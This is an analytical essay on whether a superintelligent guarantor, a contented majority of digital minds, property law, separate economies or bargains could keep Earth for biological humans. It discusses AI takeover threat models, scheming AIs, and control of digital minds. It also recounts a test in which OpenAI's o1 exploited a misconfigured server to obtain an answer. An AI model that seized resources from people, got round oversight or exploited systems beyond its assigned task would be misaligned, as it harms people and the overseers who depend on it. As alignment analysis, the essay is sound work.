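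Yudkowsky's Sysop would offer everyone alive a choice between uploading, with a six-billionth share of the Solar System, and staying on "Old Earth", either permanently or while they decided. He calls the people who stay "pedestrians" because they keep to human limits and twentieth-century technology. He says pedestrians are slow but still have rights, and "you can't just run them over." He thinks it would be fair to leave them the planet if the fraction of humanity that stays is at least as large as Earth's fraction of the Solar System's mass. Earth has about one part in 330,000 of that mass, so only about 18,000 people out of six billion would need to stay.

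But Yudkowsky would not write the reserve into the Sysop's goals. The refuge would exist only if people wanted it, and he suspects that the whole scenario is too familiar to be right. He sees even the Sysop as only a means to an end, and a friendly AI would adopt or reject it depending on the likely results.

Bostrom's note on singletons covers control over territory but doesn't mention a human reserve. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses "sovereign" for an AI with an open-ended mandate to act in the world in pursuit of broad, long-range goals. The AI in his Milky Way example, which would leave one galaxy to humans and remake the others, would have to be a sovereign.

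In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), Goertzel proposes a temporary AI guardian for the whole planet. It would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, and would have worldwide surveillance and an enormous force of robots. It would prevent dangerous technologies while people decided what kind of future they wanted, then hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Goertzel hopes that people who "prefer to remain legacy humans" could then do so, but he doesn't propose reserving land for them. His journal article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) also considers a nanny that would hold back superintelligence forever.

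In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes several more guardians, which Conn (2017) summarizes in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*. A "gatekeeper" interferes only as much as it must to stop anyone from building another superintelligence. A "protector god" promotes human happiness and hides so well that many people doubt it exists. A "benevolent dictator" runs society openly, enforces strict rules and divides Earth into sectors to suit people with different tastes. The book's clearest human territory is in another scenario, the "libertarian utopia", which divides Earth into zones for machines, zones for everyone and zones for humans only. Property rights protect the human zones, with no supreme AI to enforce them.

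Yudkowsky comes closest to proposing a supreme AI that guards Earth for biological humans, but he treats the reserve as a possible side effect. Anyone who wants a permanent guarantor has to put the design together from these parts.

### Staying stronger than everyone else

A singleton, by Bostrom's definition, can prevent any internal or external threat to its own supremacy. The guarantor therefore has to be stronger than any alliance that weaker rivals might form against it, and remain so while the rest of the economy grows.

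A single superintelligence could guarantee the reserve by holding other minds back, as the gatekeeper and the AI Nanny do. Goertzel's nanny has a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence, so it remains the most intelligent only by preventing anyone else from building something smarter. He compares this to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. According to Conn, Tegmark's gatekeeper leaves the world with robots of slightly less than human intelligence and halts technological progress forever. This might protect Earth very well, but it would prevent the other half of the plan, in which digital minds far beyond the human level fill the cosmos.

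If the guarantor lets other minds improve, it has to stay more powerful than any alliance of them. It might do this by keeping 60% of all computing power for itself as the economy expands. The reserve would then require far more resources than the land and sunlight inside it. Shulman and Bostrom suggested giving humans 0.01% of all resources, but guarding that share could take thousands of times as much. Supporters of digital minds might object that all this hardware could be running happy lives. But the guarantor would benefit digital minds too. Bostrom thinks that a singleton could prevent arms races and a wasteful rush to colonize space. If digital minds wanted such an arrangement anyway, protecting Earth as well might take few additional resources.

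The guarantor would have to react quickly because digital minds can multiply so fast. Yudkowsky suggests slowing them down by requiring anyone who creates a new citizen to give it a minimum amount of matter, energy and computing power, perhaps enough to run it at full speed for as long as the universe lasts. A group that wanted to multiply into an army would first need to gather these resources for every soldier.

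The superintelligence would also have to detect threats in advance. Goertzel relies on surveillance, which he expects to become cheap and universal for other reasons. Cameras can reveal a shipyard but not what a computer is calculating, and digital conspirators might need only computation until the day they acted. Bostrom notes that wider use of cryptography could make some kinds of singleton harder to establish. To be sure of detecting a plot, the superintelligence would need to read the contents of every large computer, including the thoughts of any digital minds running on it.

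Yudkowsky expects the Sysop to do some of this watching on Earth too, with a presence that is "utterly unobtrusive, one hopes", in case a resident tries to absorb their neighbours or builds an AI at home to torment it.

### Keeping the same goal for a million years

To outgrow its rivals, a guarantor must keep redesigning itself, and each new version must keep the previous version's goal. If each upgrade has a one in 10,000 chance of corrupting the goal, an AI that upgrades once a year has only a 37% chance of keeping it for 10,000 years. For a 90% chance of keeping it for a million years, the risk at each upgrade would have to be about one in ten million.

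The most detailed case that this is possible is *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022). It argues that advanced AI would make it feasible to preserve a detailed set of values without losing any information, and to build institutions that competently pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Lock-in is a state of affairs so well entrenched that it persists for a very long time. According to *What is lock-in?*, Riedel had earlier described one route to it, in which an AI singleton's values don't change over time and are therefore locked in.

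Human institutions drift partly because their members die and the replacements read the founding documents differently. An institution staffed by AIs could store exact copies of its original members. It could check each new version against those copies, and restart a copy if the current staff seemed to have strayed.

Keeping several copies of its goal also lets the institution correct accidental damage. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of corruption every year, and once a year the institution compares the copies and repairs any that differ from the majority. With three copies, the chance that most of them go wrong in the same year is about one in 3,400. With eleven, it is less than one in two billion, and the chance of it happening at all in a million years is below one in 2,000. These figures assume that errors strike each copy independently, as radiation damage might. If the designers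 made a mistake in the goal itself, all eleven copies would contain it, and the repairs would preserve it.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's strongest claim about how long an institution could last assumes that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself. It also assumes that the designers can make AIs that faithfully pursue the chosen values, and that no stronger outside power, such as an alien civilization, can intervene. The argument is about what would be technically feasible, so it doesn't show that such an institution is likely or would be good.

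In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case for the importance of this century. He calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and says it had no in-depth technical report behind it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman later supplied much of the missing detail, but nobody has shown that any institution kept its values fixed for even a ten-thousandth of the period they consider.

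Preserving the wording of a rule is also much easier than applying it. Suppose the founders write that no digital mind may interfere with Earth. Centuries later, a company in space wants to build a mirror that will dim the Sun by a tenth of a percent for one afternoon a year. Another group asks to deflect an asteroid heading for Peru. Gene therapy has made most residents immune to cancer, and someone objects that they no longer count as biological humans. The guarantor has to decide all these cases without an answer in the text.

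Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could store the minds of people whose judgment it trusts and consult them when something new comes up. For a reserve, these might be uploads of the people who drafted its rules. They would understand what the drafters meant far better than a court reading an old text. But Earth's biological residents would live under the judgment of digital copies of people who had died a million years earlier.

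### When an order takes four years to arrive

Even on one planet, the guarantor would have to leave most decisions to local parts of itself, because messages take time to travel, and it would have to make sure that none of those parts rebelled. Tegmark points out that a message takes about a tenth of a second to cross Earth and return. To a small AI that performs an operation every billionth of a second, that delay would feel as long as four months does to a person. He compares making such an AI ask a planet-wide one for permission to sending letters across the Atlantic in Columbus's time.

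The delay is far longer between stars. The nearest star after the Sun is 4.25 light-years away. If digital minds there began building a fleet to seize Earth, the guarantor would see the shipyards 4.25 years later, and its order to stop would arrive at least 8.5 years after the work began. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a human would experience that delay as 8,500 years. If the colony doubled its industry every year, that industry would be about 360 times as large by the time the order arrived.

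Once the fleet leaves, Earth may get very little warning, because the ships arrive soon after the light that shows them leaving. The table assumes that the ships travel at a constant speed and that the guarantor sees them leave.

| Speed of the fleet | Journey from the nearest star | Warning | Warning from 100 light-years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 42.5 years | 38 years | 900 years |
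| 50% | 8.5 years | 4.25 years | 100 years |
| 90% | 4.7 years | 5.7 months | 11 years |
| 99% | 4.3 years | 16 days | 1 year |

Spies in the colonies wouldn't help much, since their reports can't travel faster than light. The superintelligence therefore has to build the rule reserving Earth into each colony, or be able to defeat any force that comes back.

A superintelligence could enforce the rule from within the colonies by sending a copy of itself with every ship. The copy could close an illegal shipyard on the day work began. Alternatively, the colonists could be minds that want Earth left alone. Bostrom would count either arrangement as a singleton, because his definition includes a civilization whose members all share the same basic values, or one in which a self-enforcing moral code has spread to everyone.

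The reserve could survive a few failures. If copies of the guarantor settled 100 billion stars and one in a billion of them went wrong, about 100 colonies would be out of control, each surrounded by loyal colonies that could contain it. The main danger is a fault that appears in many colonies at once.

A guarantor defending the Solar System directly could use the whole Sun, while attackers would have to carry their weapons across space. But if the guarantor stayed at home, it could eventually face an enemy with the resources of thousands of stars. Whether it could hold off that enemy depends on how well defence works against the best possible weapons, and Yudkowsky says "it could go either way."

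It would be prudent to do both, and the guarantor would have to be ready before the first settlers left. A ship that left at 99% of the speed of light without a copy of the guarantor aboard would be almost impossible to catch. If it had a ten-year head start, a pursuer travelling at 99.9% of the speed of light would need about 1,100 years to catch up.

### What if the goal is wrong?

A guarantor whose goal is to keep Earth for biological humans forever might ban emigration, or make people have children whenever the population fell. It might decide that a woman with a memory implant is no longer a biological human and deport her. It could do exactly what its designers had asked and still become the "zookeeper" on Conn's list, an AI that keeps some humans around who feel like animals in a zoo and lament their fate.

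Goertzel would reduce this risk by giving his nanny a strong inhibition against doing anything most people would oppose if they knew of it in advance, and a mandate to listen to thoughtful humans who think it is misinterpreting its goals. He concedes that it might also misinterpret the mandate to listen. He doesn't claim his solution is perfect, and asks only whether the risk is smaller than that of having no nanny.

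LessWrong's *Nanny AI* reports Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's objection that programming a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in programming a fully friendly AI. Goertzel thinks a nanny would be much easier because it would never radically rewrite itself, so its designers wouldn't have to work out how its goals could survive that. His reply is reasonable for a guardian that serves for 200 years and limits everyone else's technology, but it doesn't apply to a permanent guarantor of an Earth reserve, which would have to keep rewriting itself to stay ahead of the digital minds it lets grow.

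Yudkowsky hoped to avoid fixed rules. His ideal AI would understand what its programmers were trying to achieve, and would do the right thing even if they were all wrong about what that was. Such an AI wouldn't deport the woman with the implant. But it might also decide that the reserve itself was a mistake, perhaps because it found Shiller's case for replacing humanity convincing. The more firmly designers fix the reserve in the AI's goals, the less it can correct any mistakes they made in describing the reserve.

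### All the eggs in one basket

Bostrom writes that if one state goes bad, others may overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or show its people a better way to live. Under a singleton, no independent power would be left to do any of this, and a guarantor that stopped caring about humans would already be stronger than everyone who might defend them.

Yudkowsky answers that many independent superintelligences would be worse than one, and compares them to cards drawn from a deck. Each rules its own territory, and most are good, while a few are evil but keep to themselves. But if you turn over enough cards, "sooner or later you'll turn up the ace of spades", an aggressor that devours everyone who isn't behind perfect defences. If each new superintelligence had a 1% chance of being that aggressor, the chance of meeting at least one would be 63% in the first hundred and 99% in the first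 five hundred. A single guarantor with a 10% chance of going bad would be the safer choice if more than ten others were likely to appear.

This comparison assumes that one aggressor could defeat all the good superintelligences together. If they could combine to stop it, each additional superintelligence might make everyone safer. The comparison also assumes that people take the guarantor's 10% risk only once, but each upgrade to the guarantor may bring a new risk.

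Even perfect defences wouldn't satisfy Yudkowsky, because a ruling class could create trillions of digital minds behind them and torture them, and nobody outside could intervene. This is a strong reason to want a guarantor with power over every territory, though it has little to do with protecting humans. People who care only about a secure Earth might prefer a world where every territory has perfect defences.

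Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies within itself so that some could flourish if others stagnated. A guarantor could apply this idea to its own design by using several independently built minds that all had to agree before it used force on Earth. This would make the guarantor less likely to attack residents, but it might also slow their defence, and Earth would have no protection if the minds disagreed while a fleet was 16 days away.

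### Who writes the rules, and who can change them?

Goertzel sees two ways to install an AI nanny. Someone could build it and put it in charge without asking anyone, or the most powerful governments could cooperate far more closely than they do now. Bostrom warns that creating a singleton by force would carry serious risks where other groups have significant power. An agreement among governments would be less dangerous, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect an institution to last longest under such an agreement. But it would let the leaders of one generation bind every later one, along with digital minds who would vastly outnumber them.

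Yudkowsky replies that programmers shouldn't make this decision. He lists several objections to a Sysop, including that nobody can trust one entity with so much power and that imposing any single moral rule on everyone is unacceptable. If such an objection is sound, he argues, a friendly AI will recognize this and leave many independent civilizations in place. He also thinks people fear power because humans evolved to abuse it, and that an AI need not share that flaw. This might reassure someone who worries that the guarantor will become greedy, but it offers less to someone who thinks people should decide such things for themselves, since the AI would be judging whether its own rule was acceptable.

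A guarantor with a narrow job would leave more decisions to residents. It would enforce only the border and a ban on building rivals, while residents wrote their own laws on schools, medicine and marriage. But if the founders drew the border badly, or left the woman with the implant on the wrong side of it, residents would need a way to change the founders' rules too.

Goertzel deals with this by limiting his proposed AI nanny to 200 years. A more intelligent AI then takes over, and what people have learned in the meantime can shape its goals. A time limit is much less attractive for a reserve, because residents would have to trust a new and stronger guarantor at each handover, and a single bad successor could take everything.

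Residents could have the power to amend the rules by voting instead. Outsiders who wanted Earth could then try to persuade voters to give it up, rather than fight the guarantor. Minds much cleverer than humans might be very good at this. The guarantor could block their campaigns, but it would then be deciding what residents may hear before they vote.

A better compromise might be to make some changes harder than others. An ordinary majority could widen the definition of a resident or relax a rule about medicine, while giving up territory might take 90% of the vote on two occasions 50 years apart. If a clever campaign won the first vote, people would have 50 years to reconsider before the second. The founders would have to build this procedure into the guarantor's goals from the start, because an AI whose goal was to keep the original rules forever would have strong reason to stop anyone from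 adding it later.

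## Could law, trade or a balance of power guarantee it instead?

If a single guarantor turns against humans, nobody is left to stop it. The alternative is to rely on many digital minds, who might leave Earth alone because they want to, or because they would lose too much by taking it. Thompson (2025) points out in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* that constraining a powerful agent is not a new problem. Writers on digital minds have tried to adapt several of the usual solutions.

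### A contented majority

Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a "supermajority of high-welfare digital minds" that want humans and animals to stay protected. These minds would uphold the laws and institutions this requires and design their successors to do the same. They would need no ruler, because nearly everyone else would oppose anyone who tried to take Earth.

Digital minds would have to pass on the wish to protect humans through many generations. Owners may delete digital minds as soon as newer models appear, so a generation might last only a month. If one new mind in a thousand failed to inherit the wish, and its successors lacked it too, half the population would have lost it after 693 generations, or about 58 years. Designers could slow this loss by checking each new model against the originals, but a large and diverse population would have many designers, and some might not check.

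A minority that never wanted to protect Earth could also overtake the majority by growing faster. Suppose 99.9% of digital minds want to protect Earth. Suppose also that a group putting all its resources into growth doubles every year, and that using a share of them for anything else slows its growth in proportion. If the majority uses 0.01% of its resources to protect humans, a minority that puts everything into growth needs about 100,000 years to catch up. But these minds are also supposed to live well. If the majority uses 10% of its resources to enjoy life, the minority catches up in about 100 years. Using resources for enjoyment therefore endangers the arrangement much more than using them to protect humans.

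The majority could prevent this by limiting how fast anyone may multiply, with the quotas or bonds that Shulman and Bostrom suggest. It would have to start while it was still the majority and enforce the limits around other stars as well as at home.

Shulman and Bostrom also hope that designers could add the wish in a "light touch" way, so that it causes no inner conflict and doesn't interfere with a mind's other activities. A mild wish would put its owners at little disadvantage, so competition would eliminate it slowly. But minds that care only mildly about Earth might give it up to get something they want more.

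Guive Assadi, who works at a company that sells training environments to AI developers, expects values to drift even if people give the first AIs good ones. He told Filan (2026), in episode *48* of the podcast AXRP, that people will make and copy many kinds of AI over time, and that later kinds will gradually diverge from the first. He therefore wants a system that protects human property even when AIs no longer care about humans.

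### Property that AIs need too

In *Prefer law to values*, the economist Robin Hanson (2009) compares humans in an age of far more capable robots to retirees choosing a country. A retiree has few skills to sell, so she worries less about her neighbours' values than about whether they will rob her. Hanson thinks humans could have a long and prosperous future if the law that keeps the peace among robots also keeps the peace between robots and humans. Matthew Barnett has since defended a similar view.

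Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* (last edited in January 2026) gives a fuller version of the argument. He asks why the rest of America doesn't seize Alaska's property, which is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution to make it legal, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they don't mainly because every other owner would then wonder who was next, and people would stop working and investing. He would let AIs earn wages and own property so that they have the same reason to leave human property alone, even if humans do no useful work.

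His main evidence that seizing property damages an economy is Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks took over industry and requisitioned grain. He says industrial output fell by 80%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall the seizures caused. The Bolsheviks also threatened nearly every property owner in the country, whereas AIs might take property only from humans.

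Katja Grace explains in *Might law save us from uncaring AI* why law can protect the weak even when nobody pities them. Anyone who wants to rob a minority has to recruit a majority of those who enforce the law, and each person they approach might report them. The recruits also have to worry about the precedent, since a group that has robbed one minority can more easily rob another. Powerless people are still protected as long as enough powerful agents uphold the law. But if three agents have as much power as everyone else combined, they can conspire far more easily than millions could.

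### An exception for humans

AIs could respect each other's property while taking everything from humans. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this to a man who takes eggs from a hen in his barn, which nobody would see as evidence that he is a thief. AIs also might not need to judge each other by how they treat humans. They might instead inspect each other's minds for dishonesty, or oversee the building of a new AI that both sides trust. Humans couldn't take part in these arrangements because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one made to cheat them.

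Assadi replies that people don't trade with animals such as ants because ants can't understand an offer, while humans can. Two parties can also live under one law without being equally sophisticated. A man selling ice cream on a beach may understand nothing about how Amazon is organized, yet Amazon doesn't take his stock. But he is protected by police and courts that Amazon doesn't control, while people on Earth might have to rely on the AIs themselves for protection.

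Filan raised a narrower case with Assadi, in which AIs take property only from those who produce nothing. Assadi answered that most AIs would be foolish to allow that precedent, because newer models will eventually make them obsolete and they will then live off their savings, just as humans do. Assadi added that if a few AIs were so good that they would never become obsolete, they might still leave humans alone for fear that weaker AIs would go on strike. Filan suggested that the strongest AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the hardware. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might destroy their own computers first.

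Filan also pointed out that humans don't spare pigs in the hope that AIs will one day spare humans. Assadi said that most people have never thought about that reason for sparing them, whereas AIs will always know that stronger AIs may follow them. He added that the comparison isn't quite parallel because animals don't respect a rule against killing either.

AIs that fear becoming obsolete have a good reason not to support robbing those who are no longer useful. But they could still support robbing biological humans, because they won't become biological humans themselves. Assadi doubts that the world would divide between digital and biological minds if humans and many kinds of AI had worked together for years in the same companies.

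Grace thinks such a clear line would be dangerous, because when a society divides cleanly in two, an attacker can expect everyone on his own side to join him. Robbing the other side may also look like a special case that sets no precedent for robbing anyone else. Grace suggests that a wide range of robots and human-robot mixtures would protect people by blurring the line. She warns against giving the two groups separate laws or having them use entirely different systems, "like foreign nations".

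An Earth reserve comes close to what Grace warns against. It gathers biological humans in one place, perhaps under their own laws, and it may exclude the uploads and enhanced people who would have made the boundary between humans and digital minds less clear. Its supporters could reduce the danger by giving humans the same kind of legal title to Earth that a mining company has to an asteroid. Reserves for other groups under the same law would also help. If billions of outdated digital minds lived in protected regions of their own, as in Baum and Owe's shells, an attack on Earth would alarm them all.

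### Isolation and bad bargains

The reserve's isolation could also make it more vulnerable over time. The British colonization of Tasmania is the clearest case Assadi knows of in which one people gained by taking everything from another. Rising seas had cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years earlier. Europeans arrived around 1800 with far better technology than the Tasmanians. They shared no law with the Tasmanians and, according to Assadi, found no Tasmanian authority to negotiate with. He thinks AIs are more likely to take everything if a powerful, sharply separate AI society suddenly encounters human society. People on Earth could end up in much the same position as the Tasmanians if they stayed within present human limits for 12,000 years while digital minds kept improving.

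Taking part of Earth might benefit an AI even if taking all of it didn't. Thomas Jefferson wanted tribes such as the Cherokees to adopt modern farming, so that they would need perhaps a tenth of their land and the United States could have the rest. Assadi told Filan that this would have been a "semi-coerced sale" and that it was economically rational, though he didn't call it just. Andrew Jackson's government later took the Cherokees' land and sent them to Oklahoma, which Assadi considers a serious mistake because other tribes could no longer trust American promises. An AI might likewise offer people excellent farms and medicine in exchange for every continent but one, and keep its promise so that others would still trust it.

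Property law gives little protection against such offers. *On Owning Galaxies* suggests that an advanced AI could find a legally binding way to get people to sign away everything they own. A ban on selling Earth would prevent this, but as a special rule for humans, it would also reinforce the distinction between humans and digital minds that Grace wants to weaken.

Assadi accepts that property law offers little protection if one AI can do everything it needs by itself. He sees a 5–10% chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve their own software so fast that one might pull far ahead of the rest. He puts the chance of something like human extinction or slavery at about 5–10% if people follow his advice, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

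### Would the two economies drift apart?

Shared law works best when humans and AIs live and trade together. *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium*, a 2025 forum post, relies on separation instead. It argues that the economy of artificial superintelligence (ASI) would soon become too fast and too complicated for humans to take part in. Superintelligences would want resources that mean nothing to us, which the post jokingly calls "hyperwaffles", and would move to orbit, the deep ocean or the asteroids to get them. People would go on trading with each other in food, crafts, care and art. After a few generations, it might seem to them as if superintelligence had never happened.

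According to the post, forcing the two economies together may be the greatest danger. If governments tried to make a superintelligence serve the human economy, it would have to compete for things that humans need, and it might come to see humans as enemies.

Commenters doubted that humans would survive until the separation. One suggested that a growing superintelligence might block the Sun for a year or a decade to gain computing power before learning to do without Earth. Another pointed out that resources in space are harder to reach from Earth than resources already here. Earth also has working mines, factories and power stations that could be used to make the first asteroid-mining machines. Even if AIs used Earth for only a few decades before moving on, they might leave it uninhabitable.

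The author replied that getting resources from space isn't that much harder, and that Earth has only a tiny part of the Solar System's mass. The author argued that people therefore need to make Earth only slightly harder to take apart than everything else "to buy time". That might delay Earth's destruction until everything else had been used, but it wouldn't rule it out. The author conceded that "Nothing guarantees safe passage through this phase", and that separation would fail if a superintelligence ran short of resources early on or needed something found only on Earth.

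The post describes how a reserve might feel to its residents better than it explains what would protect it. If people later built a second superintelligence to serve the human economy, the first might treat them as a threat, so the author doesn't rely on drift alone and wants both sides to commit in advance to staying apart. Someone would have to enforce that bargain.

### Why keep a promise to someone who can't punish you?

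Humans have the most to bargain with before AIs can manage without them. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that current law wastes this opportunity. AI companies own their AIs and can switch off or reprogram any whose goals differ from the company's. An AI with such goals has reason to resist, and its resistance gives humans more reason to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides would be better off at peace than at war, but each does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

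Promising not to switch AIs off wouldn't solve this, because humans can't credibly commit to keeping that promise as AIs become more capable. A treaty in which each side agreed not to destroy the other would be no better, because a side that had been destroyed couldn't sue over the breach.

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who wrong them. Humans and AIs could then make billions of small deals, such as trading computing power for a cancer cure, and courts could enforce each one. The long-run profits from trade would be worth more than winning a conflict that ended it.

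Trade gives both sides a good reason to keep the peace only while humans have something to sell. Suppose an AI gains 1 unit a year from trading with humans, who will be useful to it for 50 years, and would gain 10 units by seizing everything they own. It gets 10 units if it attacks at once and 50 if it stays peaceful, but 60 if it trades for 50 years and then attacks. People who see this coming may decide not to trade at all, or to attack first.

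This is a commitment problem. Both sides might be better off if the AI could bind itself today to leave humans alone after year 50, but it cannot prove that it will. Salib and Goldstein think humans may stay useful for longer than many expect, partly through comparative advantage, meaning they could still sell what they are least bad at. That would only delay year 50, and a reserve is meant to protect people who may have nothing left to sell.

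Recent work on deals with AIs has concentrated on whether AIs can trust humans. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers deals with AIs that secretly have their own goals but are too weak to take over. Humans would compensate them for helping to make later, more dangerous AIs safe. The post calls credible commitments a fundamental challenge, since the AI has to believe that humans will honor the deal. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* suggests that companies announce a special phrase and use it only when telling an AI the truth. Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, also tries to make human promises believable.

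*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends giving priority to deals that both sides can complete and check soon, without relying on long-term promises. An Earth reserve would be nearly the opposite. Humans would do their part within decades, by creating AIs, giving them rights and letting them leave, while the AIs would have to do theirs for as long as anyone lived on Earth. Humans could hand over space in instalments, but this would give AIs a reason to comply only until the last one.

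Humans would do better to ask for something they can receive while they still have bargaining power. An early AI could earn its compensation by helping to design successors that want Earth left alone, or by finding flaws in a proposed guarantor. Humans would then depend on what the successors wanted rather than on the first AI's promise, but they would still need to check the first AI's work. Assadi raises this problem with "treaty bots", AIs that the parties to an agreement design together to enforce it. One party could hide a back door in the design, and a less sophisticated party, as humans would be in a deal over Earth, might be unable to find it.

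People could combine some of these guarantees, for example by using an early bargain to secure a friendly majority or fair property law. Separation is harder to combine with the others, because AIs that have no dealings with humans lose nothing by breaking off relations. The table also includes the single guarantor for comparison.

| Guarantee | What it relies on | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A single superintelligence | It stays stronger than all its rivals and keeps the right goal | Its goal is wrong or changes, and nobody can correct it |
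| A contented majority of digital minds | They want Earth protected and pass the wish on | Their successors lose the wish, or a minority without it grows faster |
| Shared property law | AIs fear that seizing human property would endanger their own | AIs make an exception for biological humans, or one AI outgrows the rest |
| Separate economies | AIs want resources that humans don't use | AIs use up Earth first because it is nearest |
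| Early bargains | Each side still has something the other wants | AIs stop needing humans and break their promises |

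## Would a superintelligence that does not value humans spare Earth?

Some people think Earth would need no protection from a superintelligence that does not value humans, because space is so large that the AI would have no use for one small planet. Tipler's prediction that AIs will leave Earth for good is a version of this. The view is also popular among effective accelerationists ("e/accs"), who want AI to develop as fast as possible.

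Yudkowsky replies in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* that an AI would not spare Earth just because the loss would be small. Earth is about 6,400 kilometres in radius and 150 million kilometres from the Sun, so it receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. An AI that enclosed the Sun in collectors and left a gap for Earth would lose that fraction of the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky compares this to the same fraction of the $170 billion he credits to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate. That is $77, which Arnault could easily afford to send you but won't.

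Sparing Earth would take only a tiny share of a superintelligence's resources, just as $77 is a tiny share of Arnault's fortune, but this gives little reason to expect Earth to be spared. Whether Arnault buys a $77 cookie depends mostly on whether he wants one, and very little on how rich he is. If he spent $77 at a time on purposes chosen at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion of them, and there are far more possible purposes than that.

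Commenters on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* thought Arnault was a poor example. One put his gifts to charity at around $100 million, or about 0.1% of his wealth, which is some two million times the fraction of the Sun's light that Earth needs. Another pointed out that humans would only be asking to keep what they already have, which people grant more readily than a gift. These points are fair about Arnault, but they apply to an AI only if it shares some of his generosity or his reluctance to take things from others. The argument from the size of space was supposed to show that an AI would spare Earth even if it had neither trait.

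If an AI did care about people, it would need only a small part of the Solar System to look after them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion bodies need about 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

Yudkowsky's argument is therefore narrow, as he says. It shows that the size of space would not protect people on Earth from an AI that wants more energy and doesn't care about them. It leaves open whether a real AI would care slightly.

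The argument also assumes that at least one superintelligence will want all the Sun's light, when it might be content with a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky answers that if a company built an AI that escaped into the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He also thinks that training AIs on hard problems makes them persistent. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program that had failed to start. It found a misconfigured server, used it to launch a new copy of the program, and had the copy print the answer. This shows persistence at an assigned task, but it doesn't show a desire for unlimited energy. If there are many superintelligences, though, one with that desire is enough to endanger Earth unless the others restrain it.

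### Trade and its alternative

Humans might also be able to pay for their sunlight through trade with a superintelligence. Under David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Salib and Goldstein think comparative advantage may keep people useful for longer than many expect.

In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either batch. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45.

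So trade saves Freedonia one hour. Now suppose that it could get rid of the Sylvanians and farm their land, and that this would save it two hours. Trade would still be better than no trade, but conquest would be better than either. Ricardo's law compares only the first two, and assumes that both countries go on existing. It didn't protect horses from slaughter after cars arrived, because a horse's work was no longer always worth the cost of its feed. It also didn't ensure that Europeans would let Native Americans keep their land, which could be worth more to the Europeans than anything its owners would make or sell.

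Trade would give a superintelligence a reason to spare humans only if they turned Earth's sunlight into something it wanted more than whatever it could make from the same light. They would also have to produce it with fewer resources than any other supplier. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, adds that even an AI that wanted trading partners could take humans apart and build better partners from the material.

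### The price of a month

Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author and colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives two more reasons why an indifferent AI would kill everyone. It could burn both the Sun and Earth's living matter, so it wouldn't have to choose between them. And people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real threat to the first. He thinks taking humans apart would be easier than watching them forever.

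Carl Shulman disagreed about the resources needed to watch humans. He replied that once an advanced AI economy exists, several superintelligent police for every human would use little energy compared with human bodies.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a broader objection in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*. He guessed that killing humans would gain an AI only between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources, mostly by saving time. The AI would start with Earth's existing industry, and if it expanded as fast as possible, the heat and pollution could make the planet unlivable long before a swarm of solar collectors blocked the Sun. He guessed that keeping Earth livable would slow the AI by about a month.

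Even a month's delay would lose the AI some resources, because galaxies keep passing out of reach. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi's post about a bargain for Earth, cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that three galaxies are lost each year, or about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. This implies about 15 billion reachable galaxies, more than Armstrong and Sandberg's 4 billion, but only the fraction matters here. A month's delay would lose about one part in 60 billion.

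Yudkowsky compared the sunlight that reaches Earth with the Sun's total output, but an AI that plans to settle other galaxies would compare it with the light of every star it can reach. Earth's sunlight is about four parts in 10³⁰ of that total. A month's delay would lose the AI more than a billion billion times as much, but this is still a tiny fraction of the total. The same share of Arnault's fortune would be about $3.

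The AI could keep people alive without spending most of that $3. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), estimates that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's resources. Keeping humans alive in shelters while the oceans boil would use less, and keeping them only as uploads might take a trillionth or less. An AI with very little concern for people might therefore keep them alive without preserving Earth.

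All these figures are for a patient AI with no rivals. If an AI values resources less the longer it has to wait for them, a month's delay makes everything it will ever get worth a little less. The table gives the loss as a fraction of what the AI would otherwise have had.

| The AI's situation | Cost of a month's delay |
|---|---|
| Patient and without rivals | 1 part in 60 billion |
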